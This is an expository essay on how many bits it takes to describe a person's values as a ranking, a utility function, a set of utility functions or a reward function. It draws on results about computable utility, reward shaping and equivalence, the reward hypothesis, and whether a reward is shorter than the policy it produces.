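To go from preferences to utilities, Richter and Wong build a measuring scale out of reference bundles:

1. A program searches for an endless list of reference bundles with no ties between them, chosen so that whenever x is better than y, some reference bundle lies strictly between them.
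2. It labels the reference bundles with the fractions between 0 and 1, giving better bundles larger fractions.
3. To find the utility of a bundle x, it compares x with more and more reference bundles, and spends longer and longer on each comparison.
4. The smallest label among the reference bundles it has found to be better than x is an upper bound on the utility of x. The largest label among those it has found to be worse is a lower bound.
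5. The two bounds close in on a single number, and the program stops when they are close enough for the accuracy requested.

The construction uses only strict preferences because, as explained below, a program often cannot confirm that two bundles tie.

Richter and Wong do not discuss program length, but a bound on it can be derived from their proof. Let K(≻) be the length of the shortest program that confirms the strict preferences, and let K(u) be the length of the shortest program that calculates u to any requested accuracy. The steps above are the same for every preference, so we can write them once and attach them to any program for ≻. The reverse conversion is also a fixed piece of code. Therefore

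| min K(u) − K(≻) | ≤ c,

where the minimum is over all utility functions that represent ≻. The constant c depends on the universal computer and the number of goods, but not on the preference. One case needs separate treatment. If a person is indifferent between all bundles, the search for reference bundles never finds any. But a very short program can give every bundle a utility of 0, so a large enough c covers this case too.

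### Why cardinal utilities take more bits

The 37.3 bits of spacing in the ten-outcome example come from ranking lotteries as well as sure outcomes, since two people who rank the ten outcomes identically can still disagree about which gambles to take. The use of numbers cannot account for these bits if ordinal utilities take about as many bits as the ranking.

Requiring a ranking of lotteries to come from a utility function greatly reduces the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose each lottery assigns Mina's three meals probabilities in multiples of 10 percent. There are 66 such lotteries, and an arbitrary strict ranking of them takes about 308 bits. Only 192 of these rankings come from a utility function, so specifying one of those takes 7.6 bits, only 5 more than the 2.6 bits it takes to rank the three meals.

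The saving depends on the axioms, particularly independence, and not everyone accepts that rational people must follow them. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, which Lopez-Wild mentions, also takes account of a person's attitude to risk. For example, a cautious person might put extra weight on unlikely but very bad outcomes. A description of that person's preferences would then need to include their attitude to risk as well as their utilities, and the bisection method would mix the two.

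The main result of Lopez-Wild's paper is a computable version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The original theorem shows that a utility function exists but does not generally provide a program for computing it. Its classical proof shows that some probability makes a person indifferent between an outcome and a lottery, but not how to compute that probability.

Lopez-Wild adds the condition that, roughly, a program can list everything better than any given simple lottery and everything worse than it. A simple lottery has finitely many outcomes, with probabilities that are fractions. Under this condition, the utility function is computable too. The proof resembles bisection. It starts with two lotteries R and S, with S better than R, and sets their utilities to 0 and 1. For any fraction q between 0 and 1, the mixture that gives S with probability q and R otherwise has utility q. A program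 can therefore find upper and lower bounds on the utility of any lottery between R and S by comparing that lottery with these mixtures. A similar method covers lotteries worse than R or better than S.

The theorem covers infinite sets of outcomes, such as all amounts of money, and it also covers lotteries with continuous probability distributions. The converse is that a computable utility function always gives preferences of this kind. Lopez-Wild proves it only for sets of outcomes that are "computably compact", which include finite lists. Whether the converse holds without this requirement is an open question.

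For a finite list of outcomes, the same derivation as before shows that the shortest program for a cardinal utility function and the shortest program for the person's preferences over lotteries differ in length by at most a constant. Anyone who finds that the utility function is more complex than a ranking of the outcomes has therefore compared preferences over lotteries with preferences over outcomes.

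The extra description length can also be very small for a particular person. If her utility for money is its square root, a few more symbols are enough to extend a description of her ranking of amounts to her ranking of gambles. But the shortest description of the cardinal function can be at most a constant shorter than that of the ranking of sure outcomes, because a fixed program can compute that ranking from the exact utilities.

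### Ties and other limits

These equivalences depend on what counts as a computable preference. Gérard Debreu's theorem states that a complete and continuous preference ordering has a utility function. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) shows that this can fail when everything has to be computable ("recursive" is an older word for computable). Anyone who relies on the constant bound should therefore check that the preferences meet Richter and Wong's definition.

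Ties cause a more practical problem. Suppose a program calculates the utilities of two bundles digit by digit, and the first million digits agree. The next digit could still differ, so the program can't yet report a tie. If the utilities are equal, it may never be able to. Richter and Wong note that indifference is generally not computable, even when strict preference is.

Requiring a program to recognise ties could change an estimate of complexity from finite to infinite. A short program may be enough to confirm strict preferences, but there may be no program that also recognises every tie, in which case the complexity is infinite under the usual definition. This problem does not arise for a finite list of outcomes whose utilities are ordinary fractions, because a program can check whether two fractions are equal. For most estimates of human values, it seems reasonable to round the utilities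 and accept a few mistakes about near-ties.

### Incomplete preferences as sets of utilities

A single utility function ranks every pair of lotteries, so it cannot represent a person whose preferences have gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's solution, mentioned in the previous section, is to drop completeness, keep independence and a form of continuity, and use a set U of utility functions:

P ≽ Q exactly when E_P[u] ≥ E_Q[u] for every u in U.

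One lottery is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function. If one lottery has the higher expected utility under some functions and the other has it under others, the pair is unranked.

Suppose Mina has two utility functions. The first gives curry 1, pizza 0.4 and soup 0, and the second differs only in giving pizza 0.7. Both rank curry above pizza and pizza above soup, so her ranking of the meals has no gaps. But she can't rank pizza against an even chance of curry or soup, because that gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, which is higher than pizza's utility on the first and lower on the second. An estimator who asked only about sure meals would miss this gap.

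Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Adding a third function that gives pizza 0.5 doesn't change the preferences, because whenever the first two functions rank two lotteries the same way, the third ranks them that way too. As with single functions, a fair estimate uses the shortest set.

When preferences cover only sure outcomes, even an infinite set of utility functions can have a short description. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) studies the set of all utility functions compatible with a preference relation. When there are finitely many options, a finite list of inequalities defines this set. Each inequality requires the better option in a ranked pair to have at least as high a utility as the other. A program can produce these inequalities from the incomplete ordering, so the description of the whole set need be at most a constant longer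 than that of the ordering.

Incomplete preferences over lotteries can take many more bits to encode. Suppose a person has a definite best and worst outcome among ten, and each of the other eight has a separate range of possible utilities. Specifying each range to the nearest hundredth takes 12.3 bits, as with the gap in Aumann's cocoa example, so the total is about 105 bits, compared with 59.5 for a single utility function. But the possible utilities may not form separate ranges, because how Mina values one dish may be tied to how she values another. With several outcomes, the set of possible utilities can have any number of corners, and each corner might need its own description. The number of bits therefore has no general upper limit unless the estimator also limits the shape of the set.

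### Assuming that utilities are linear

Giving each outcome its own number quickly becomes impractical. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, thought it "most unlikely that any real person could store and process" utility and probability functions as rich as those in decision theory. A common simplification is to describe each outcome by a few features and assume its utility is a weighted sum of them.

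*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. It described each possible outcome by six objectives, including the years of life gained per donor heart, the survival rate on the waiting list and the transplant rate among disadvantaged patients.

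They first considered a much weaker assumption, that utility is monotone, meaning that it never falls when one objective improves and none gets worse. They proved that finding the best outcome for two people with arbitrary monotone utilities over d objectives can require them to communicate a number of bits that grows exponentially with d. This holds even if the method is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

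The proof uses outcomes that have the same positive score on half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 such outcomes. None of them is at least as good as another on every objective, so any combination of them can be acceptable under a monotone utility function. To find an outcome they both accept, the two people have to compare two arbitrary lists that mark each outcome as acceptable or not, and earlier results show that this takes communication roughly proportional to the length of the lists.

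The theorem is about communication between two people, but for one person, recording an arbitrary list of verdicts on the same outcomes takes 184,756 bits. With only six objectives, there are just 20 such outcomes, so this construction alone doesn't show that the heart study needed a simpler model. A finer scale gives a better reason to think it did. If each of the six objectives has ten levels, from 0 to 9, there are 55,252 outcomes whose levels add up to 27. Again, none is at least as good as another on every objective, so an arbitrary monotone utility function can take at least 55,252 bits to record.

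A linear utility function needs only six weights. Since multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no preference, we can require them to add up to 1. Rounded to hundredths, the weights then take about 26.5 bits to encode.

Zilberstein and colleagues could therefore learn a person's weights from a short questionnaire. Each question showed two possible results of the allocation system, and participants chose one or answered "too close to call". The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each on average, then ten random questions to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8 percent of the test answers exactly, or 80.0 percent excluding the "too close to call" answers. On average, years of life gained received the largest weight, 0.37, and the distance the heart travels received the smallest, 0.04.

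A linear function can miss several kinds of preference. Someone might insist that the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients stay above some minimum, care less about each extra year of life as the total rises, or refuse to trade survival for any reduction in travel. The researchers looked for such preferences by giving language models the participants' answers and written explanations. Among the 13 participants who explained at least one answer, the linear model predicted 82.3 percent of the test answers and the best language model predicted 79.2 percent. This is some evidence for the linear model, but the language models may have been poor at using the explanations. The sample was small, and more than half of the participants had doctorates.

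The wrong predictions could come from inconsistent answers or from preferences that aren't linear, and the heart study can't easily separate the two. The kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed are more informative because participants answered some questions more than once. Given how often people changed their answers, no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1 percent of the repeated comparisons. A linear model predicted 89.9 percent, and adding a squared term for each feature, which raises the number of weights from five to ten, increased this to 92.5 percent. Most of the linear model's avoidable errors therefore seem to come from leaving out curvature.

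Even so, the errors had little effect on the decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the more complex model as correct and found that deciding with the linear one lost about 1 percent of the possible welfare. On three other datasets, the loss was at most 4 percent. The squared terms did not clearly improve predictions on those datasets, but the participants had answered far fewer questions, so some curvature could have gone undetected.

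The heart study's questionnaire covered only sure outcomes, so it also doesn't show how participants would rank lotteries. Suppose a participant's true utility is the square root of the weighted sum. She would give the same answers as someone whose utility is the weighted sum itself, but she would be more cautious about a policy that might do very well or very badly. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to ask about lotteries, and their description of her values would need extra bits to record the answers.

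## Encoding values as a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each step, so it can describe preferences over long histories in far fewer bits than a separate utility for every history. This works only if a model of the environment supplies the states and the person's preferences over histories can be represented by a sum of rewards over steps. If how much she values a step depends on what happened earlier, the model needs a memory, and an estimate of the complexity of her values has to include the bits that describe that memory.

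### Paying by the step

Most Markov decision processes discount later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the current action and sometimes the next state.

If Mina has three possible meals each night, a month of 30 dinners has 3^30 possible sequences, or about 206 trillion. An arbitrary utility function needs a number for each sequence. Her reward function needs only nine numbers, one for each combination of last night's dinner and tonight's. It takes fewer bits because it can't express most preferences over months. For example, it can't express a wish to have soup exactly five times, because she can't tell from last night's dinner how often she has had soup.

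As with utilities, the individual numbers in a reward function mean little. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as syntax, whose meaning is the preference over policies that the rewards produce. Two reward functions that look very different therefore mean the same thing if they produce the same preference.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if the process runs forever, because every policy gains the same total. If the process might end, adding a constant can change which policy is best.

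*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the process and gives nothing. The first reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 1 from both rewards but ending the process still gives 0, always playing safe is worth 0 and always taking the risk is worth 1/3, so the risky policy becomes the better one.

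A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for states where the process ends. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. Over n steps the potentials of all the states in between cancel, so the total changes by γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the long run, every policy that starts in s_0 loses the same amount, Φ(s_0), and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only shaping and positive scaling are certain to do so.

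Shaping can add any number of useless bits to a reward function. Suppose an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and gets a reward of 1 whenever a move leaves it in the top right corner, and 0 otherwise. A few lines of code specify this. Then give each of the 100 squares a random potential from 0 to 127, which takes 7 bits per square, and shape the reward with γ = 0.9. Moving from a square with potential 90 to a neighbour with potential 20 adds 0.9 × 20 − 90 = −72 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.9 × 90 − 20 = 61. The discounted extra reward for the round trip is −72 + 0.9 × 61 = −17.1. Any other two-step trip that returns to the first square gets the same extra reward, so shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer one of these trips over another.

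The optimal policies are the same as before, but for almost every choice of potentials the reward function takes about 700 more bits to describe. Subtracting the old rewards from the new ones gives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every move, and a short program can solve these equations for all 100 potentials. A much shorter description of the shaped reward would therefore give a much shorter description of the potentials, which randomly chosen numbers rarely have.

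An estimate should therefore use the shortest equivalent reward function, just as it should use the shortest equivalent utility function. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a practical way to look for simple equivalents by training a neural network to choose the potential that minimises some loss function. The loss could be a rough stand-in for description length, but it must change smoothly with the rewards.

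### Equivalent for what purpose?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function make no difference for various purposes. One change it adds to the list is redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same.

For example, when Mina orders curry, she gets soup instead one time in ten. If she had pizza the night before, her rewards are 10 for curry and 0 for soup, so ordering curry gives her an average reward of 9. Rewards of 8 for curry and 18 for the unwanted soup also average 9, so they lead to the same orders.

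| What has to stay the same | Which changes are free |
|---|---|
| Preferences over lotteries between whole histories | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| The choices of an agent that makes more mistakes when less is at stake | Shaping and redistribution, but not scaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

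The last row allows the most changes. For example, the reward can be 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action, which leaves out how bad each mistake is.

If only the ranking of all policies in one known environment matters, we can put rewards into a standard form. For each state and action, we calculate how much expected reward the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. We then divide every loss by the largest one, unless they are all zero. The standard reward for an action is minus its scaled loss. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the losses. Redistribution doesn't change them either. One fixed program can calculate the standard form from the environment and any equivalent reward function, so given the environment, the standard form is at most a constant number of bits longer than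 the shortest equivalent reward function. It also removes the 700 bits from the grid example.

The reduction can be much larger. With 100 states and four actions, a reward that may also depend on the next state has up to 40,000 entries. Arbitrary entries between 0 and 1, rounded to hundredths, take about 266,000 bits. The standard form takes about 2,200 bits. Each state has at least one action with no loss, so it needs only 2 bits to name that action, plus the losses for the other three.

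This saving is valid only in the environment used to calculate it. Suppose the kitchen starts running out of curry every other night. Under Mina's original reward, ordering curry now gives an average reward of 5, so she should order pizza, which gives 7. Under the redistributed reward, ordering curry after a night of pizza gives an average of 13. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose consequences differ between two environments, redistribution in the first can produce any average reward in the second. Shaping doesn't have this problem, because it preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Anyone who wants a description of human values that still works in new situations should probably allow shaping and scaling but not redistribution, even though this makes the description longer.

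### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined whether Markov rewards are enough for this in finite environments. They considered three kinds of task:

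- A set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must earn more than every unacceptable one. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie.
- An ordering of policies, which the expected totals must match.
- An ordering of trajectories, meaning histories of a fixed length, which the totals must also match.

They proved that, for each kind, some tasks have no Markov reward. Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, where the task is to take each action in exactly one state. In Mina's terms, lunch and dinner alternate, she orders curry or pizza at each, and she wants one of each every day. The state records only which meal it is. Her two acceptable policies are curry then pizza (CP) and pizza then curry (PC). A policy's total reward is the sum of a part that depends on her lunch order and a part that depends on her dinner order, so

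V(CP) + V(PC) = V(CC) + V(PP).

If both acceptable policies earned more than both of the others, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no Markov reward can express her wish.

Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. The position doesn't show which way the agent has been moving, so the reward can't depend on whether the agent turns. A blog post on the same work, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), gives a similar example, in which a robot should circle an obstacle either clockwise or anticlockwise.

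The 2021 proof shows only that some finite environments have an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho later restated the result as if it held for every finite environment, which is false. If an environment has only one state, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by rewarding the acceptable actions.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward. The share with one fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. It was often higher when the acceptable policies didn't have to be equally good. The researchers warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

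A simple case shows how few tasks a Markov reward can express. Suppose an agent passes through n states in a fixed cycle and has two actions in each. There are 2^n policies, so specifying an arbitrary set of acceptable ones takes 2^n bits. If the acceptable policies must tie for the highest reward, a Markov reward can make only the first action best in each state, only the second, or both equally good. This gives 3^n possible sets, so specifying one takes about 1.6 bits per state. With ten states, that is 15.8 bits, compared with 1,024 for an arbitrary set. With four states, there are 65,535 non-empty sets of policies. Markov rewards can express 81 of them if the acceptable policies must tie, and 1,881 if they may earn different amounts.

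People's goals are not random sets of policies, so these fractions are weak evidence of how often a real goal would fail. Some of the failures also seem unimportant. One of Abel and colleagues' tasks requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can enforce this, but the action makes no difference to what happens, so a description of someone's values doesn't seem to need it.

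Anyone estimating the length of a reward function can first check that a suitable one exists. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task or shows that there is none, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm works when rewards can take any value, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard when only finitely many rewards are possible, so no efficient method is known for that version. An estimate in bits might require coarsely rounded rewards, and finding one that works could therefore be much harder.

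### Moving the bits into the state

The usual fix is to add memory to the state. If the state at dinner also records what Mina had for lunch, a Markov reward function can give 1 whenever her dinner is different. On a grid of 100 squares, the state could record which of the four directions the agent moved in first, or that it hasn't moved yet, which gives up to 500 states. The reward is then −1 for any move in a different direction from the first.

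*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes the reward machine, a general tool for this. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a rule for assigning reward. Adding the current memory state to what the agent observes makes the reward Markov again.

The description of the task now has two parts, and someone who measures only the reward will get too low a figure. A fixed program can take the environment, the memory rule and the reward, and work out how the policies rank. Therefore, up to a small term for joining the programs together,

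K(task | environment) ≤ K(memory rule | environment) + K(reward | environment, memory rule) + c.

More memory can make the reward shorter, but it can't reduce the sum of the two parts below the complexity of the task itself.

In the extreme case, the memory rule contains a complete theory of human values and sets a flag to 1 whenever events are going well by that theory. The reward function then only has to return 1 when the flag is 1, which takes a few bits to specify. This is the same trick as building a universal computer on which human values have a one-bit description. The trick may be harder to spot when a state contains a variable such as "wellbeing" or "consent", since a reward that refers to the variable looks simple only because someone has already defined it.

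*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) avoids an arbitrary choice of memory by deriving it from the preferences. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever plan the person follows next, and remain equivalent after any further step. Under certain axioms, the result is the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. If Mina's enjoyment depends only on last night's dinner, three memory states are enough. If it depends in an arbitrary way on everything she has eaten, no histories merge, and by the thirtieth night the memory needs about 69 trillion states.

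A very large memory can have a short description, and the smallest memory doesn't always have the shortest one. Suppose Mina wants to try as many different dishes as possible from a menu of 100. She gets a reward of 1 for each new dish, so the memory has to record which dishes she has tried. It has 2^100 possible states, but a single line of code can update it. Multiplying the number of states by 7 bits would give a far too large estimate of the description's length.

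### When preferences over histories reduce to a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when no extra memory is needed. They start from preferences over lotteries between histories, where a history is any finite sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u represents them. A reward then always exists in a weak sense. The reward for a step t after history h is the increase in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h), though in general calculating it requires a memory of the whole history.

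For a Markov reward, the preferences must satisfy one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step t before two histories A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If γ(t) is 1, for example, a coin flip between "t then A" and B must be as good as a coin flip between "t then B" and A.

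Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all these axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

They have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The discount may differ between kinds of step, so with k kinds of step, k rewards and k discounts fix the utility of every history, however long. Mina has nine kinds of step, so 18 numbers are enough.

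Her wish for one curry and one pizza a day violates the new axiom. She prefers pizza at dinner if she had curry at lunch, and curry if she had pizza. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a later preference but can't reverse it, because the step only multiplies that preference by a factor of zero or more.

Many ordinary human values seem to depend on the past. Handing over £50 is good if it repays a debt but may be foolish otherwise. An action can matter because someone promised to do it, and whether a punishment is fair depends on what the person did. A Markov reward can capture these values only if the state records debts, promises and offences. Specifying what counts as a promise could easily take more bits than specifying the reward for keeping one.

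Adding memory to the state doesn't fix every failure. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one expected total while keeping another within a limit, such as running a taxi service as fast as possible subject to a cap on expected accidents. These goals can violate independence and continuity, in which case no utility function over histories represents them. An estimator would have to record the limit separately.

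Under their theorem, the reward is unique up to positive scaling, so potential shaping no longer leaves the preferences unchanged. These preferences also rank unfinished histories, and shaping changes the total reward of a history that stops in state s_n by γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). If the agent on the grid had preferences like these, the random potentials would describe which squares it preferred to stop on, and the 700 bits would describe part of its values. Anyone estimating the complexity of a person's values therefore needs to decide whether that person has preferences over unfinished histories before choosing an equivalence class.

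### Utilities over whole histories

Another option is to drop rewards and assign a utility directly to each history. If the estimate includes the memory, this changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant number of bits. A fixed program can turn a utility function over finite histories into a reward function by using the history as the memory and the increase in utility as the reward. Another fixed program can turn a memory rule, a reward and a discount into a utility function by adding up the discounted rewards. Mina's wish to try new dishes is equally short as a utility function, which just counts the different dishes in the history.

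Wyeth and Hutter developed this approach for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises its expected total reward. They allowed any continuous utility function over whole histories in place of the total reward, and proved that an optimal policy still exists without assuming that the environment is Markov.

Their version has to specify how to value histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and one interpretation is that the agent might die where the prediction ends. If utility is a sum of rewards, the value of such a history is the total reward received before it ends. A general utility function has to assign a value to each history that could end early, which may take extra bits. Wyeth and Hutter also consider an interpretation on which the hypothesis doesn't predict what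 comes next, so there is no death to evaluate. For human values, the first interpretation seems hard to avoid, because people die and care about when and how. A reward function that gives zero after death encodes one attitude to death, and encoding a different attitude may require a longer description.

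## Whether a reward function is shorter than the policy it produces

Given a description of the environment, an optimal policy takes at most a constant number of bits more to describe than its reward function, and it may take far fewer. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually say the reward is shorter. It often is when both are written as tables, circuits or programs that have to run quickly. A reward may also be easier to learn from limited data, but that doesn't mean it takes fewer bits to describe.

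### The succinctness claim

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied how to work out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that a reward function is a more succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task than a policy is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) repeats the claim and calls it a presupposition of the whole field.

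Abbeel and Ng use examples rather than a proof to support the claim that a reward function is shorter than the policy it produces. They note that simple rewards often explain complicated behaviour. For instance, some researchers have explained how primates move their limbs by assuming that they keep the motion as smooth as possible. One of Abbeel and Ng's own experiments uses a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks that each have a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward. Listing the blocks with rewards and the size of each reward to the nearest hundredth takes about 70 bits on average, while writing the policy as a table with one of four moves for every square takes 32,768 bits.

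They also suggest that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is short in English, but they doubt that they could specify a reward for driving well in terms of a model's states. The English phrase is short because the reader already knows what happiness is.

### A bound on optimal policies

Suppose we have a program for the reward, a program for the environment and a planner that finds an optimal policy for any finite environment and reward. We can join them into one program that runs the planner on the other two and prints the result. Therefore

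K(optimal policy) ≤ K(reward) + K(environment) + K(planner) + c,

where c covers the instructions for joining them. This assumes that each program marks its own end. Otherwise we need a small extra term to record where one stops and the next begins.

The planner can be the same for every reward. A standard method starts with a guess at how good each state is and improves the guess by repeatedly looking one step ahead. If we also have the environment for free, the bound becomes

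K(optimal policy | environment) ≤ K(reward | environment) + c.

A reward can therefore be much shorter than its optimal policy only if the policy has to contain information about the environment, or if we measure length differently. The bound doesn't cover people's mistakes, because modelling them requires a different planner.

### A grid with one goal

An agent on a 10-by-10 grid without walls gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square, where it stops. It discounts later rewards, so it should take a shortest route. Specifying the goal square takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. A table of moves for the other 99 squares takes 99 × 2 = 198 bits, about 30 times as many.

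This comparison is misleading because it sets a compressed reward against an uncompressed policy table. An uncompressed reward table, which marks each square as rewarded or not, takes 100 bits. If we have the map and a path-finding program, we can specify the policy by naming the goal, so the policy also takes about 6.6 bits plus a constant. Anyone who has the policy can also find the goal by following the moves until they stop, so neither description can be much shorter than the other.

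The constant matters on a grid this small. A path-finding program could easily take several hundred bits, so the 198-bit table would then be the shorter way to write the policy from scratch. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the goal takes 20 bits and the table takes about two million, so the program and goal together are much shorter than the table.

Ties between equally good moves can add bits to a policy's description. On the 10-by-10 grid, 81 squares are in a different row and a different column from the goal, and each has two equally good moves. This gives 2^81 optimal policies. If an agent settled every tie with a coin flip and then always followed the results, its policy would typically take about 81 more bits to describe. The bound applies to a policy that breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as always moving sideways first.

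Walls make the policy longer than the reward, but only for someone without the map. Suppose the grid is a maze with exactly one route between any two squares. There are about 5.7 × 10^42 such mazes, so specifying an arbitrary one takes about 142 bits. The whole maze can be worked out from the optimal policy, because the policy's 99 moves pass through each of the 99 openings once. Without the map, the policy therefore typically takes about 149 bits, while the reward still takes 6.6. The extra 142 bits describe the walls, not the goal. If someone rearranges the walls, the reward still describes the task, unlike the old policy. This seems a good reason to call the reward transferable, whatever its length.

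Tables can also overstate the size of a policy in less artificial problems. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies problems where the best action changes only at a few boundaries. For example, a shopkeeper might reorder whenever stock falls below some level. If there are 1,000 possible stock levels, a table of "order" or "wait" takes 1,000 bits, but naming the threshold takes only 10 bits. Pokou shows that, under suitable conditions, the difficulty of reconstructing a policy depends on the boundaries rather than the number of states.

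### Limits on time and circuit size

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) describes environments built around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward and the transitions in these environments, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its size and depth measure how much computation it takes to get an answer. Checking whether a given choice makes the formula true is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding a choice that does, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one.

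Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time. The optimal policy therefore has a short program, because a few lines of code can try every combination of settings for the variables. With 100 two-valued variables, however, the program might have to try 2^100 combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion a second. If an estimate allows only programs that finish in a reasonable time, a short reward function no longer guarantees a short policy, because the planner may be too slow to qualify. The policy might then need an enormous table of answers worked out in advance.

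Yudkowsky limits his thesis about the complexity of value to methods that developers could feasibly use, so a measure that limits a program's running time may suit it better than K. Under that measure, it could matter a great deal whether an estimate is about what people want or about the best way to get it.

### The value function

The value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. The function Q(s, a) gives the expected total for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the grid without walls, with a discount of 0.9, a square d moves from the goal has a value of 0.9^(d−1). If the goal is in a corner, d ranges from 1 to 18, and a table of the 99 distances takes about 413 bits, over twice as many as the table of moves.

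Under K, given the environment and the discount, the Q-function takes about as many bits as the reward. A fixed program can compute Q from the reward, and another can recover the average reward for each action from Q:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state, so it can't be much longer than Q, but it can be much shorter.

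Feng and Zhong also designed environments that give a different order, based on the problem of finding the output of a logic circuit. In these environments, small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward and the optimal policy, but not the optimal values. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs other environments where a circuit of this kind can compute the reward but not the optimal Q-function. Feng and Zhong suggest a possible hierarchy in which the model of the environment, including its reward, is easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. Their constructions show that these gaps can occur, but don't show that they occur in most environments.

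The difference matters when an estimate relies on people's ratings of how good various situations are. Mina might rate a cookery course highly only because of the meals it would lead to. Her rating then combines what she wants with what she believes the course would do, so an estimate based on such ratings could include many bits that describe the world.

### Preferences that never affect a choice

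A policy can be much simpler than the values behind it. Suppose Mina has a strict ranking of 100 meals, but her restaurant only ever offers curry, pizza and soup, and never runs out. Her policy is to order curry every night. Specifying which of the three she orders takes 1.6 bits. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of all 100 meals takes about 525 bits. A third of the possible rankings put curry above the other two, so her policy leaves about 523 bits of the ranking undetermined, including whether she prefers pizza to soup.

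Ng and Russell use "degeneracy" to mean that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. They propose choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as clearly as possible. This gives a definite answer, but it can't recover preferences that had no effect on the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids the problem by finding a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, without necessarily identifying that reward.

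The shortest reward function that fits a policy is never much longer than the policy, because a reward function can reward the agent for following that policy. If, given the environment, a person's actual values take many more bits to describe than her policy does, the extra bits describe something her policy doesn't reveal.

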